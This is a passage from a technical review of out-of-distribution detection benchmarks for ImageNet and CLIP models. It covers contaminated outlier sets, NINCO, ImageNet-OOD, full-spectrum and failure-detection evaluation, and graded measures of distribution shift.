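| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images to which a ResNet-50 confidently gave a listed name | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | images that human labellers approved one by one | 4.9% |
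| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

The two clean sets are clean for different reasons. People looked at each OpenImage-O picture before including it, while the plant set is clean because ImageNet-1K has very few plant classes for its photographs to match. The makers of the other sets mostly relied on class names. With samples of this size, a share near 40% is uncertain by about five points either way, which is not enough to change the conclusion.

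The shares depend on a strict definition. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no listed object appears anywhere in it, including the background. They argue that a detector that accepts a photograph of an unlisted animal because it has found a few oranges in the background has made a correct identification. If the test counts that as an error, the problem will get worse as models get better at seeing small or half-hidden objects. A user might still want the photograph flagged because its main subject is unlisted. Judging images only by their main subject would lower the shares, but many images would still have to be thrown out.

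### Why checking the names is not enough

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the outlier class is itself an ImageNet-1K class or a subtype of one. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet-1K has a "hay" class. The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely coincides with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom". In incidental contamination, the outlier class doesn't overlap with ImageNet-1K, but a particular image also shows an ImageNet-1K object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky, a plate next to a table knife, or a zebra in a picture of stripes.

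Many of the ImageNet objects in Textures seem incidental to its categories. An earlier clean-up removed four of the 47 categories (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled) because they matched the ImageNet classes bubble, honeycomb, spider web and spiral. The audit still found ImageNet objects in 20.0% of the remaining images, compared with 25.6% of the full dataset.

Several of the sets use WordNet, the source of ImageNet's classes. WordNet arranges nouns in a tree, with "dog" above the individual breeds. A natural way to build an outlier set is to take ImageNet-21K and keep only the classes that do not match a listed class. This fails for three reasons.

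- ImageNet-21K includes both the broad and the narrow nodes of the tree, so an ImageNet-21K class can sit above or below a listed class without sharing its name. SSB counts the rainbow lorikeet as unlisted although "lorikeet" is on the list.
- The tree has odd gaps. "Police dog" is neither a parent nor a child of any other dog class, but its pictures mostly show German shepherds, which are listed. "Alley cat" has the same problem with the listed cats. A filter that removes all ancestors and descendants of listed classes, as Galil and colleagues' does, lets both through.
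- The tree relates words to each other and holds no information about what else is in a photograph, so it cannot help with incidental contamination at all.

Choosing outlier classes further away in the tree doesn't help much either. SSB-easy was more contaminated than SSB-hard, even though its classes are supposed to be further from the listed ones.

Some methods of selecting outliers probably increase this contamination. ImageNet-O keeps images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1K class, and the model may be confident because the image does contain an object from that class. ImageNet-O includes pickles, for example, which are cucumbers, and cucumber is an ImageNet-1K class. Galil and colleagues' difficulty levels also depend on the model's confidence, so classes full of ImageNet-1K objects would tend to end up in the hardest levels. CLIP's fall below the median model at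 the hardest level is therefore weaker evidence about how it handles similar classes than it first appears, although nobody has measured how the contamination is spread across the levels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a person must look at every image to make an outlier set that is both clean and difficult. An automatic filter would have to recognise objects from ImageNet classes in hard pictures, and a program that could do that reliably would already solve the task the set is meant to test.

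### What contamination does to a detector's score

Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, especially those that are best at recognising ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with two supervised classifiers, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and the weaker ResNet-50, both scored by maximum softmax probability. For both models, a probability threshold of 38% accepts 95% of ID images.

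One picture from Places shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. The ViT recognises the pole with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the benchmark records an error. The ResNet-50 is not confident in any class, so its score stays low and the benchmark records a success. Another picture shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. The ViT again scores above the threshold because of the oranges. The ResNet-50 misclassifies the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with too little confidence to pass, so the benchmark records a correct rejection.

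The size of the effect follows from simple arithmetic. Let c be the share of the outlier set that shows listed objects. Suppose a detector accepts a fraction F of the genuine outliers and a fraction a of the contaminating images. The benchmark then reports

$$F_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,F + c\,a$$

If the contaminating images score just like ordinary ID images, then a is 95% by the definition of the threshold. A perfect detector has F = 0, so on SSB-hard, where c = 0.416, its FPR@95 would be 0.416 × 95%, or about 40%. All of these counted errors would be ID images that the detector correctly accepted, but readers could not tell this from the published number.

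The same assumption gives a formula for AUROC. A random ID image outscores a contaminating image half the time, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + c \times 50\%$$

On SSB-hard, a detector with a true AUROC of 80% would score 0.584 × 80 + 0.416 × 50, or about 67.5%. A perfect detector would score 79.2% on SSB-hard and about 70% on Places.

Rearranging the first formula shows that the measured rate exceeds the true one by c(a − F), so for a given a, the gap is widest for detectors with a small F. The gap is small for a detector that accepts nearly everything, because its F is already close to a.

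Bitterwolf and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern. They scored images with a ViT, using both maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, and compared FPR@95 on the 400-image samples before and after removing the images with listed objects. On Species, the rate fell by 25.6 points for softmax and 33.2 for Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated samples had made the Mahalanobis detector's lead look smaller than it was. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the supposed errors were images that contained a listed object.

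### NINCO, an outlier set checked image by image

To replace the contaminated sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose the classes by hand to be varied and difficult, and say that the choice is not random because nobody can sample at random from everything a detector might meet. Thirty-five of the classes come from Species, which had failed the audit. The rest come from collections of food, household objects and scenes, from one ImageNet-21K class, and from pictures they gathered on iNaturalist, Flickr and similar sites.

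The audit first checked whether each candidate class could count as unlisted. ImageNet classes have several keywords, and an outlier must not fit any of them. The Sumatran orangutan failed this test. The listed class has the keywords "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "Pongo pygmaeus", and although the last refers only to the Bornean species, the others fit both. The northern elephant seal can count as an outlier because it lacks external ears and is therefore not a sea lion.

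They then checked every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. Since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they displayed a ViT's top five ImageNet predictions next to each image as a reminder. They removed any image in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible, any ambiguous image, and any image that did not show the outlier itself (iNaturalist has many photographs of animal tracks and remains). An image could have stayed in if both the ViT and the human checker missed an ImageNet object in it. Such images are probably rare, far below the 20% to 60% found in most of the older sets.

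The evaluation on NINCO covered eleven scoring methods and 28 models. The table shows some of the results, with FPR@95 and AUROC averaged over the 64 classes.

| Model | Score | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis distance | 27.5 | 95.0 |
| ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | maximum softmax probability | 51.9 | 87.2 |
| CLIP image encoder, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | softmax over similarity to class averages | 54.3 | 89.2 |
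| ResNet-50 | maximum softmax probability | 72.4 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis distance | 85.9 | 75.8 |
| Zero-shot CLIP-L/14 | MCM | 67.1 | 81.1 |
| Zero-shot CLIP-B/16 | MCM | 79.8 | 74.9 |

The Mahalanobis distance gave the best result on the list or one of the worst, depending on the network. Many published scoring methods did not reliably beat the plain softmax score. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped a great deal, but many NINCO classes also appear in ImageNet-21K, so those networks had seen labelled examples of some outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether the benefit was larger on the overlapping classes and found no substantial difference.

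They judged the zero-shot CLIP detectors not competitive with ImageNet classifiers. This is fair for CLIP-B/16, which does worse than the ResNet-50's softmax score, but a little harsh for CLIP-L/14, which is about level with the softmax score of most networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone, though far behind the best detectors. After supervised training on the listed classes, a CLIP image encoder had an AUROC 14 points higher than the zero-shot CLIP-B/16. This fits the earlier evidence that comparing images with class names leaves much of the image information unused. The fine-tuned model also received larger images, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

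Earlier tests gave conflicting results on whether MCM or the largest raw cosine is the better score, and the answer also depends on the outliers. On NINCO, the two were nearly tied for CLIP-B/16 (FPR@95 of 79.8% and 79.1%). On the cleaned samples from the older sets, which include easy outliers, MCM was clearly better, at 60.0% against 71.4%. The difference was widest on seventeen kinds of synthetic image, such as plain black squares, noise and coloured stripes, which any detector should reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images. With CLIP-B/16, MCM failed one test and the raw cosine failed fifteen. The softmax therefore helps reject very strange images but does little for the NINCO classes.

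The average over NINCO hides large differences between classes. The best detector, the ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted none of the pictures of the Mexican lime cactus but 98% of those of the Galápagos fur seal, which it confused with the sea lion. It also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders (confused with barn spiders), 84% of donuts (bagels) and 73% of chicken quesadillas (burritos). A network can tell fur seals from sea lions when both are among its classes. A ViT trained on the ImageNet-21K classes labeled 92% of the same fur seal pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion".

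NINCO also changed some rankings. For one ViT, ViM was the best detection score on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis distance overtook it on NINCO. Under the plain softmax score, ViTs pre-trained with CLIP were the best networks on the older sets, but ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, overtook them on NINCO. Contamination of the older sets is one possible reason, but NINCO also has different classes, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

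### A 2026 re-test on the cleaned samples

Bitterwolf and colleagues also released the 2,715 images that passed their audit. These allow a more direct test, since each cleaned sample has the same classes and sources as the full set it came from. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which mainly introduces another outlier set, compares the cleaned samples with the full sets using EVA02-L, a much stronger model than any of the above. EVA02-L is a supervised classifier with about 305 million parameters, trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K. For each set, the paper reports the lowest FPR@95 among 21 scoring methods.

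| Outlier set | Full set, FPR@95 | Cleaned sample, FPR@95 | Images in the cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 0.5 | 383 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8 | 4.3 | 368 |
| 360OpenSet | 11.9 | 7.2 | 236 |
| COOD | 13.8 | 9.0 | 212 |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0 | 12.3 | 309 |
| Textures | 21.2 | 9.7 | 288 |
| Places | 25.3 | 9.2 | 153 |
| SSB-easy | 30.0 | 7.3 | 151 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | 24.0 | 208 |
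| Species | 40.2 | 15.1 | 172 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2 | 35.7 | 235 |
| Average | 22.6 | 12.2 | |

After cleaning, the rate fell on all eleven sets, and the average nearly halved. The order of difficulty also changed. SSB-easy had looked almost as hard as SSB-hard (30.0% against 33.1%), but it became one of the easier sets, while SSB-hard remained difficult.

The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each. The 24.0% for SSB-hard, based on 208 images, has a margin of error of about six points either way, and so few images cannot represent most of the set's 980 classes. Picking the best of 21 methods separately for each sample adds a bias, because the lowest of 21 noisy figures tends to be too low, especially in a small sample. The drops of around a point on the two cleanest sets could easily be chance, but the drops of more than 15 points on Places, SSB-easy and Species are too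 large for that.

The arithmetic above assumes that contaminating images score like ordinary ID images, which turns out to be too strong. If they did, no detector could reach an AUROC above 79.2% on the full SSB-hard set, but EVA02-L reached 92.7%. Solving the first formula for a, with the measured rates of 33.1% and 24.0%, suggests that EVA02-L accepted roughly 46% of the contaminating images rather than the assumed 95%. The same calculation gives between 36% and 59% for Places, SSB-easy and Species. These estimates are rough, since the best scoring method differed between the full and the cleaned sets. A lower acceptance rate makes sense, though, because a pole at the edge of a road is a much less typical example of its class than the pole photographs in ImageNet. The 40% floor for a perfect detector is therefore a worst case, which applies only if the detector recognises listed objects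 equally well wherever they appear.

### How much of CLIP's gap contamination explains

Contamination worsens EVA02-L's score a lot because the model rejects most genuine outliers. Zero-shot CLIP accepts most of the near ones, so the formula gives a much smaller effect. De la Jara and colleagues measured an FPR@95 of 88.7% for MCM with CLIP-B/16 on SSB-hard. Even if CLIP accepted 95% of the contaminating images, its rate on the genuine outliers would be (88.7 − 0.416 × 95) / 0.584, or about 84%. Cleaning SSB-hard would therefore lower CLIP's FPR@95 by at most four or five points, and CLIP would still do slightly worse there than on NINCO, where its FPR@95 was 79.9%.

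One can make a similar estimate for AUROC. With CLIP-B/16, MCM averaged 68.9% on the near sets and 91.3% on the far sets, a gap of 22 points. If we take Bitterwolf and colleagues' 74.9% as its score on NINCO, its score on SSB-hard would be about 63%. Correcting for 41.6% contamination raises that to about 72% and the near average to 73.5%, which would account for five points of the gap. But a quarter of Textures also shows listed objects, and correcting for that would raise the far average by nearly three points or more. Contamination would then explain between two and five points of the gap, and the assumption behind the correction probably exaggerates even that.

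Comparing two clean sets leads to the same conclusion without any correction. In tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP-B/16 scored 75.1% on NINCO and 88.5% on iNaturalist plants, where the audit found only 2.5% contamination. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet scored 77.7% and 87.1% on the same two sets. The gap was more than 13 points for CLIP and about nine for the ResNet, so CLIP's gap was wider on clean images as well.

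Newer image-text models narrow the gap but don't close it. Rozumnyi and colleagues averaged MCM's FPR@95 over eight models, from the original CLIP to SigLIP 2, and got 60.9% on NINCO and 41.8% on iNaturalist plants. NINCO targets difficult classes, but it also includes pictures of fireworks, sky and forest paths, which have no close relative on ImageNet's class list. Its average may well understate how often a detector accepts a true near relative, such as the fur seal.

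## ImageNet-OOD: new classes separated from changes of style

NINCO keeps objects from the ID classes out of the outlier set, but most of its pictures come from collections other than ImageNet. A detector could tell them from ID images by their lighting, framing or quality without recognising that the class is new. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this shortcut in *ImageNet-OOD*, a set of 31,807 images in 637 classes. All the images come from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected pictures by the same procedure as for ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues used the set to find out how much of the recent progress in OOD detection came from recognising new classes. They tested only supervised classifiers, not CLIP, so the results bear on CLIP-based detectors only indirectly.

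### Choosing the 637 classes

ImageNet-OOD starts from the ImageNet-21K classes and, like the benchmark by Galil and colleagues, excludes the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet. It also excludes every class below "organism", because WordNet sorts living things both by biological rank and by everyday category and so lacks links between some overlapping classes, as with "police dog". For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but has no link to the cattle class.

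These rules left 5,074 classes. Checking each against all 1,000 listed classes would have taken more than five million comparisons, so the researchers compared each listed class only with its siblings, the classes that share its immediate parent. For example, the siblings of "microwave" include "food processor", "ice maker" and "oven". This left 13,831 pairs, which they compared by looking at example pictures. The manual selection took 20 hours.

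The researchers rejected classes that a person cannot reliably tell from an ImageNet-1K class. A violin and a viola look alike unless seen side by side, so ImageNet's labellers probably filed some violins under "viola". Comparing only sibling classes in WordNet misses some overlaps. For example, "aqualung" is far from "scuba diver" in WordNet, but nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a diver wearing one. The researchers caught this overlap later, when they examined the 1,000 candidate images whose ResNet-50 features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K validation images.

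Another rule covers classifiers that may have learned a broader class than the label states. A network trained only to separate dogs from vehicles could be separating animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar thing in an unfamiliar form rather than a new class. To avoid such cases, ImageNet-OOD widens each listed class as far up the tree as it can go without absorbing another listed class, and drops the candidates that fall inside the widened classes.

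ImageNet-OOD is a clean test of one kind of near outlier, mostly tools, household objects and dishes of food. It has no unlisted dog breeds or fur seals, so it leaves out the animals that detectors struggled with on NINCO. The published class list does not quite follow the rule against organisms, since it includes nine kinds of people, such as nurse and astronaut, and about three dozen plants, such as blueberry. Individual images were also checked less thoroughly than NINCO's. The final review took six hours, or about 0.7 seconds per image if it covered them all, so some listed objects probably remain in the backgrounds.

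### Drawings of listed classes against photographs of new ones

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, so a detector of new classes should accept them all. To compare them fairly with ImageNet-OOD, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured how far each image lay from its nearest ImageNet-1K image, using a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances, scored the images with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, and calculated how well the scores separated each group from ordinary ImageNet-1K images.

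At equal distance, three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct, explained below) flagged the renditions more reliably than the new classes. The researchers fitted a straight line of AUROC against distance for each dataset and compared the intercepts, which are the AUROCs the lines predict at zero distance. For Energy, the 95% interval for the intercept was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. For the maximum softmax probability, the intervals overlapped. The gap of about ten points for Energy depends on the straight-line fit. The comparison also includes renditions that the classifier misread, which a detector arguably should flag.

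Another measurement avoids the last problem by counting only correctly classified images. The researchers set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and recorded how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet-1K images | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0 | 41.9 | 53.6 |
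| Max-Logit | 17.8 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 68.8 | 85.3 |

ViM rejected more than two thirds of the renditions that the classifier had classified correctly. The softmax score also did badly, but every newer detector tested did worse.

They also show the effect on a single photograph of an ostrich. The ResNet-50 was almost 100% confident in it, and all the detectors ranked it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. The softmax score still ranked it above 95.3% of the outliers, but energy ranked it above only 83.7%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%. One hand-picked photograph is weak evidence, but it illustrates the pattern in the table.

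### Detectors on untrained networks

A detector built on a network with random weights should score about 50% AUROC on any outlier set, because the network has learned nothing that would make one image more familiar than another. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested seven detectors on five randomly initialised ResNet-50s. The detectors flagged blurred ImageNet images as outliers and gave noisy images and ImageNet-R higher scores than ordinary images. On ImageNet-OOD, their AUROC was about 50%. The same pattern appeared with two other convolutional architectures, except for the ViM detector on one of them.

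This is good evidence that ImageNet-OOD matches ImageNet-1K in simple image statistics, because some of the untrained networks should have detected a difference. It is weaker evidence about why trained detectors fail on changes of style. The untrained networks scored ImageNet-R as more familiar than ordinary photographs, whereas trained networks score it as less familiar, so the bias of the architecture alone cannot explain the trained detectors' errors.

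### Nine detectors on thirteen networks

The largest experiment averaged results over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Besides the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance, it covered seven detectors:

- Max-Logit takes the network's largest output before the softmax, and Energy combines the outputs for all classes.
- Max-Cosine uses the angle between the image's features and each class's weights.
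- KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images.
- ViM adds to the outputs a measure of how far the image's features stray from the usual directions in the training data.
- ReAct cuts off unusually large activations before scoring, and ASH-B deletes most of them.

The table gives AUROC. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. In the last three, the outliers come from ImageNet-OOD, and the ID images show listed classes in altered form. ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes.

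| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted ID images | Renditions as ID | Sketches as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
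| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

On OpenImage-O, ViM beats the softmax baseline by 4.3 points and ASH-B beats it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM matches the baseline and ASH-B falls 0.3 points behind it. Max-Cosine gains the most there, at 0.9 points. In an extra test on one ResNet-50, the older method ODIN gained 1.2 points.

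The researchers looked at the images on which the detectors differed most from the softmax score. ViM tended to reject pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to reject pictures that contain text. OpenImage-O has more pictures unlike those in ImageNet, so both tendencies would raise the detectors' scores on it.

When the ID images are in altered styles, 22 of the 27 AUROCs are below 50%. In those cases, the detector usually scores a photograph of an unlisted object as more ID-like than a sketch of a listed one. This test is harsher than most because the ID set contains no ordinary photographs. The softmax score is best in all three columns, though it leads Max-Cosine by only 0.1 points on corrupted images.

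The large shortfalls of ReAct, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance may be partly due to their settings, which the experiment took from each detector's original paper. Wang and colleagues found that ReAct was sensitive to its cut-off, and that adding it to Max-Logit changed almost nothing on SSB. Results also depend on the network, as the Mahalanobis distance's mixed results on NINCO showed. The experiment shows that more elaborate scores add little to ordinary convolutional networks, but leaves open what they add to stronger ones.

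Wang and colleagues' own figures support the main finding. With a ResNet-50, replacing the softmax score with Max-Logit raised AUROC for detecting ImageNet-R by 6.2 points (from 80.5% to 86.7%), but by 0.1 points or less on the easy and hard halves of SSB. On that network, Max-Logit's advantage was almost entirely in detecting a change of style.

### Whether to accept a sketch of a listed dog

These results count against the newer detectors only if a detector should accept familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, which researchers disagree about. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count such images as ID, as Zhang and colleagues do in OpenOOD v1.5. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests how well detectors flag them as OOD. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) labels ImageNet-Sketch pictures of known classes "closed-set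 OOD".

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that detectors should accept images that differ from the training images only in appearance, because machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training images. One of their tests uses chest X-rays from a single source for training and treats X-rays from other hospitals as ID. A detector that rejected every scan from another hospital's machine would be of little use.

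They tested a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With letters and items of clothing as near outliers, the softmax score had an AUROC of 96.1%. When they added photographs of house numbers and a second set of handwritten digits to the ID side, the AUROC fell to 36.1%. They also built a score from the average and spread of the activations in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect image style. On the original test, this score reached 99.8%, higher than any real detector, so a method could nearly solve the benchmark using mostly image style.

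Their detector, SEM, subtracts a style score of this kind from a score based on the network's final features. It reached 88.5% on the harder digit test. It was modestly better than softmax on small colour photographs (75.7% against 71.6%) but worse on the original digit test. Full-spectrum testing has since become a standard option. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports full-spectrum results for ImageNet, where a variant of ASH did best, and *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...* (2025) extends the testing to CLIP.

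However, accepting an image is useful only if the classifier then labels it correctly, and a network trained on handwritten digits may well mislabel a house number. In that case, the full-spectrum rule counts accepting the image as correct even though the classifier's label is wrong.

Wang and colleagues treat semantic and covariate shift as separate, each worth detecting. In their example, a car whose vision system has learned to recognise cars in daylight needs one detector to flag a bicycle as an unknown category, and another to warn at night that familiar categories may be harder to recognise. They say that no framing of distribution shift is uniquely optimal, and this one suits a system that can respond differently to the two warnings. A system that can only accept or reject an image must still decide whether to reject a sketch of a familiar category.

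For that case they propose outlier-aware accuracy. At a given threshold, it is the share of all images that are either accepted and classified correctly, or flagged when the classifier would have got them wrong. Averaged over thresholds on a ResNet-50, the softmax score reached 0.661, Max-Logit 0.658 and Energy 0.655. The differences are tiny, but the order is the reverse of what they found for detecting renditions.

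### Flagging mistakes instead of new classes

Outlier-aware accuracy comes close to measuring failure detection, a different definition of the task in which the detector should flag any image the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is always wrong on images of unlisted classes, but it is wrong on a sketch of a dog from a listed class only if it misnames the dog. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that failure detection is the goal given in the introductions of most OOD papers, which describe preventing silent errors in medicine or driving. The experiments in those papers instead test whether a detector can predict an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on the classifier's answers.

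Their example is a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown an ape of a breed missing from its training images. People can disagree about whether that image is an outlier, but not about whether the classifier called it an ape. They compared scoring methods from several research fields on corrupted images, new subclasses and new classes, using datasets that included tissue slides and wildlife photographs. The plain softmax score was the best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that no advanced score beat it consistently across medical datasets.

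The same thing happened on ImageNet-OOD. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted misclassified ID images as failures the detector should catch, softmax scored 86.9%, Max-Logit 84.1%, Energy 83.1% and ViM 82.5%. Max-Logit had been slightly better than softmax at detecting new classes, which are failures under either definition. Splitting the ID images by whether the classifier got them right explains why Max-Logit fell behind.

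| AUROC for separating | Softmax | Max-Logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctly classified ID images from outliers | 86.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| misclassified ID images from outliers | 54.7 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| correctly classified from misclassified ID images | 86.4 | 77.7 | 76.2 |

If the classifier is right on a share a of the ID images, the ordinary AUROC is a weighted average of the first two rows:

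$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{misclassified}}$$

With a at 77%, this gives 79.5% for softmax and 80.7% for Max-Logit, close to the measured 79.8% and 80.5%. Max-Logit loses about half a point on correctly classified images and gains 1.6 points on misclassified ones. Its advantage at detecting new classes therefore comes from giving higher scores to misclassified images, which a system meant to catch errors should score lower.

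As a compromise, Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving misclassified ID images out of tests on new classes. Only the first row then matters, and softmax leads by 0.6 points there. This removes the newer scores' advantage without penalising them for accepting ID images.

Failure detection is the better test for a system that hands doubtful cases to a person. It is less suited to collecting unfamiliar objects to teach the system new categories, because badly lit photographs of old ones are no use for that. The softmax score is poor at finding new classes. Its 54.7% in the second row means that it can hardly tell them from listed objects that the classifier misread. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) takes a middle position. It derives the best possible strategy, which has to balance detecting errors against separating ID images from outliers, and the right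 balance depends on the application.

The choice probably matters more for zero-shot CLIP than for these networks. CLIP-B/16 misclassifies about a third of the ImageNet-1K test images, and a detector should accept all of these images under one definition and flag them under the other.

### The objection that classifiers measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of benchmark. A softmax score measures how unsure the classifier is about which listed class to choose, and a feature-based score measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's feature space. Neither measures the probability that the image came from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on the listed classes doesn't require it to learn features that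 would reveal this. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, it gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the listed classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Uncertainty can also be high for images of listed classes, because many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of these classes and more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the uncertainty scores had an AUROC of about 60%. They argue that modelling uncertainty about the network's weights does not help either, because that uncertainty shrinks as the training data grows, while the number of possible unlisted classes stays the same.

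To measure how much information the features hold, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD, which no real detector could do. The classifier still did not separate the two datasets completely. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pre-trained without labels on internet images, its AUROC was below 95%. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier might remove some of it.

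In the same experiment, the best real detectors stayed well below the linear classifier, so the features contain much of the useful information and the difficulty is finding it without examples of the outliers. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Adding an "anything else" class in training has a similar limit. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers in that class recognised bottles and cans as outside its listed classes, but not hamsters and mice, which resembled porcupines, one of the listed classes.

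The softmax score can be useful even if it measures the wrong thing, since it separates ImageNet-OOD from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of about 80%, where chance is 50%. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to CLIP. CLIP learned from text about nearly everything, so the claim that the network never had a reason to learn the difference between a dog and a cat does not apply to it, but the claim about uncertainty does apply to MCM, as the invented Great Pyrenees example showed.

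### Degrees of shift instead of a yes or no

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest giving up the search for a boundary between known and new classes. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. For example, "African bush elephant" is hardly a new class when ImageNet-1K already includes "African elephant". They instead grade every ImageNet-21K image by how far it is from ImageNet-1K in class and, separately, in style.

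The grading uses a rotation of CLIP's text vectors, trained on sentences that combine class names with descriptions of style. The rotation puts class information in one half of each vector and style information in the other, and it splits the image vectors the same way. The split works fairly well: the class half classified 67.5% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, compared with 70.1% for the full vector and 7.3% for the style half. Each image is graded on its distance to nearby ImageNet-1K images in each half. There are eight levels for class and eight for style, which give a grid of 64 cells.

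Long and colleagues ran eight detectors on a supervised ResNet-50. Most gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the lowest and highest levels of class shift, but GradNorm and RankFeat barely responded to it. The softmax score's AUROC rose by 5.6 points per level of class shift and fell by 2.0 per level of style shift. Long and colleagues conclude that class shift is the main influence on detectors, which seems to contradict Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky.

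Long and colleagues changed the style of images that all count as outliers, within ImageNet-21K, where styles vary little. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky made much larger style changes, and made them to listed classes. When Long and colleagues generated images in 51 more extreme styles, such as papercut and pixel art, several detectors began to treat a strong style as a sign of an outlier. The Mahalanobis distance gained 2.9 points per level. Part of the 40-point rise also comes from the lowest level, where many images are so close to listed classes that a good detector should accept them.

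Grading avoids arguments over individual images, needs no manual labelling, and shows where a detector starts to fail. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes a related approach, treating each type of corruption and each outside dataset as a separate family. But a deployed system still has to accept or reject each image, so someone must eventually choose the level at which an elephant counts as a new animal.

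The bigger problem for work on CLIP is that CLIP itself scores the shifts. Long and colleagues call it a "referee" and assume that it measures both kinds of shift accurately because it has seen so much data. Its record on flower species and aircraft variants suggests that it doesn't. If CLIP cannot tell a fur seal from a sea lion, it gives the fur seal a low score for class shift, and a CLIP-based detector that accepts the fur seal as a known class appears to have made only a small mistake.

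## ImageNet-X: outliers taken from ImageNet's own classes

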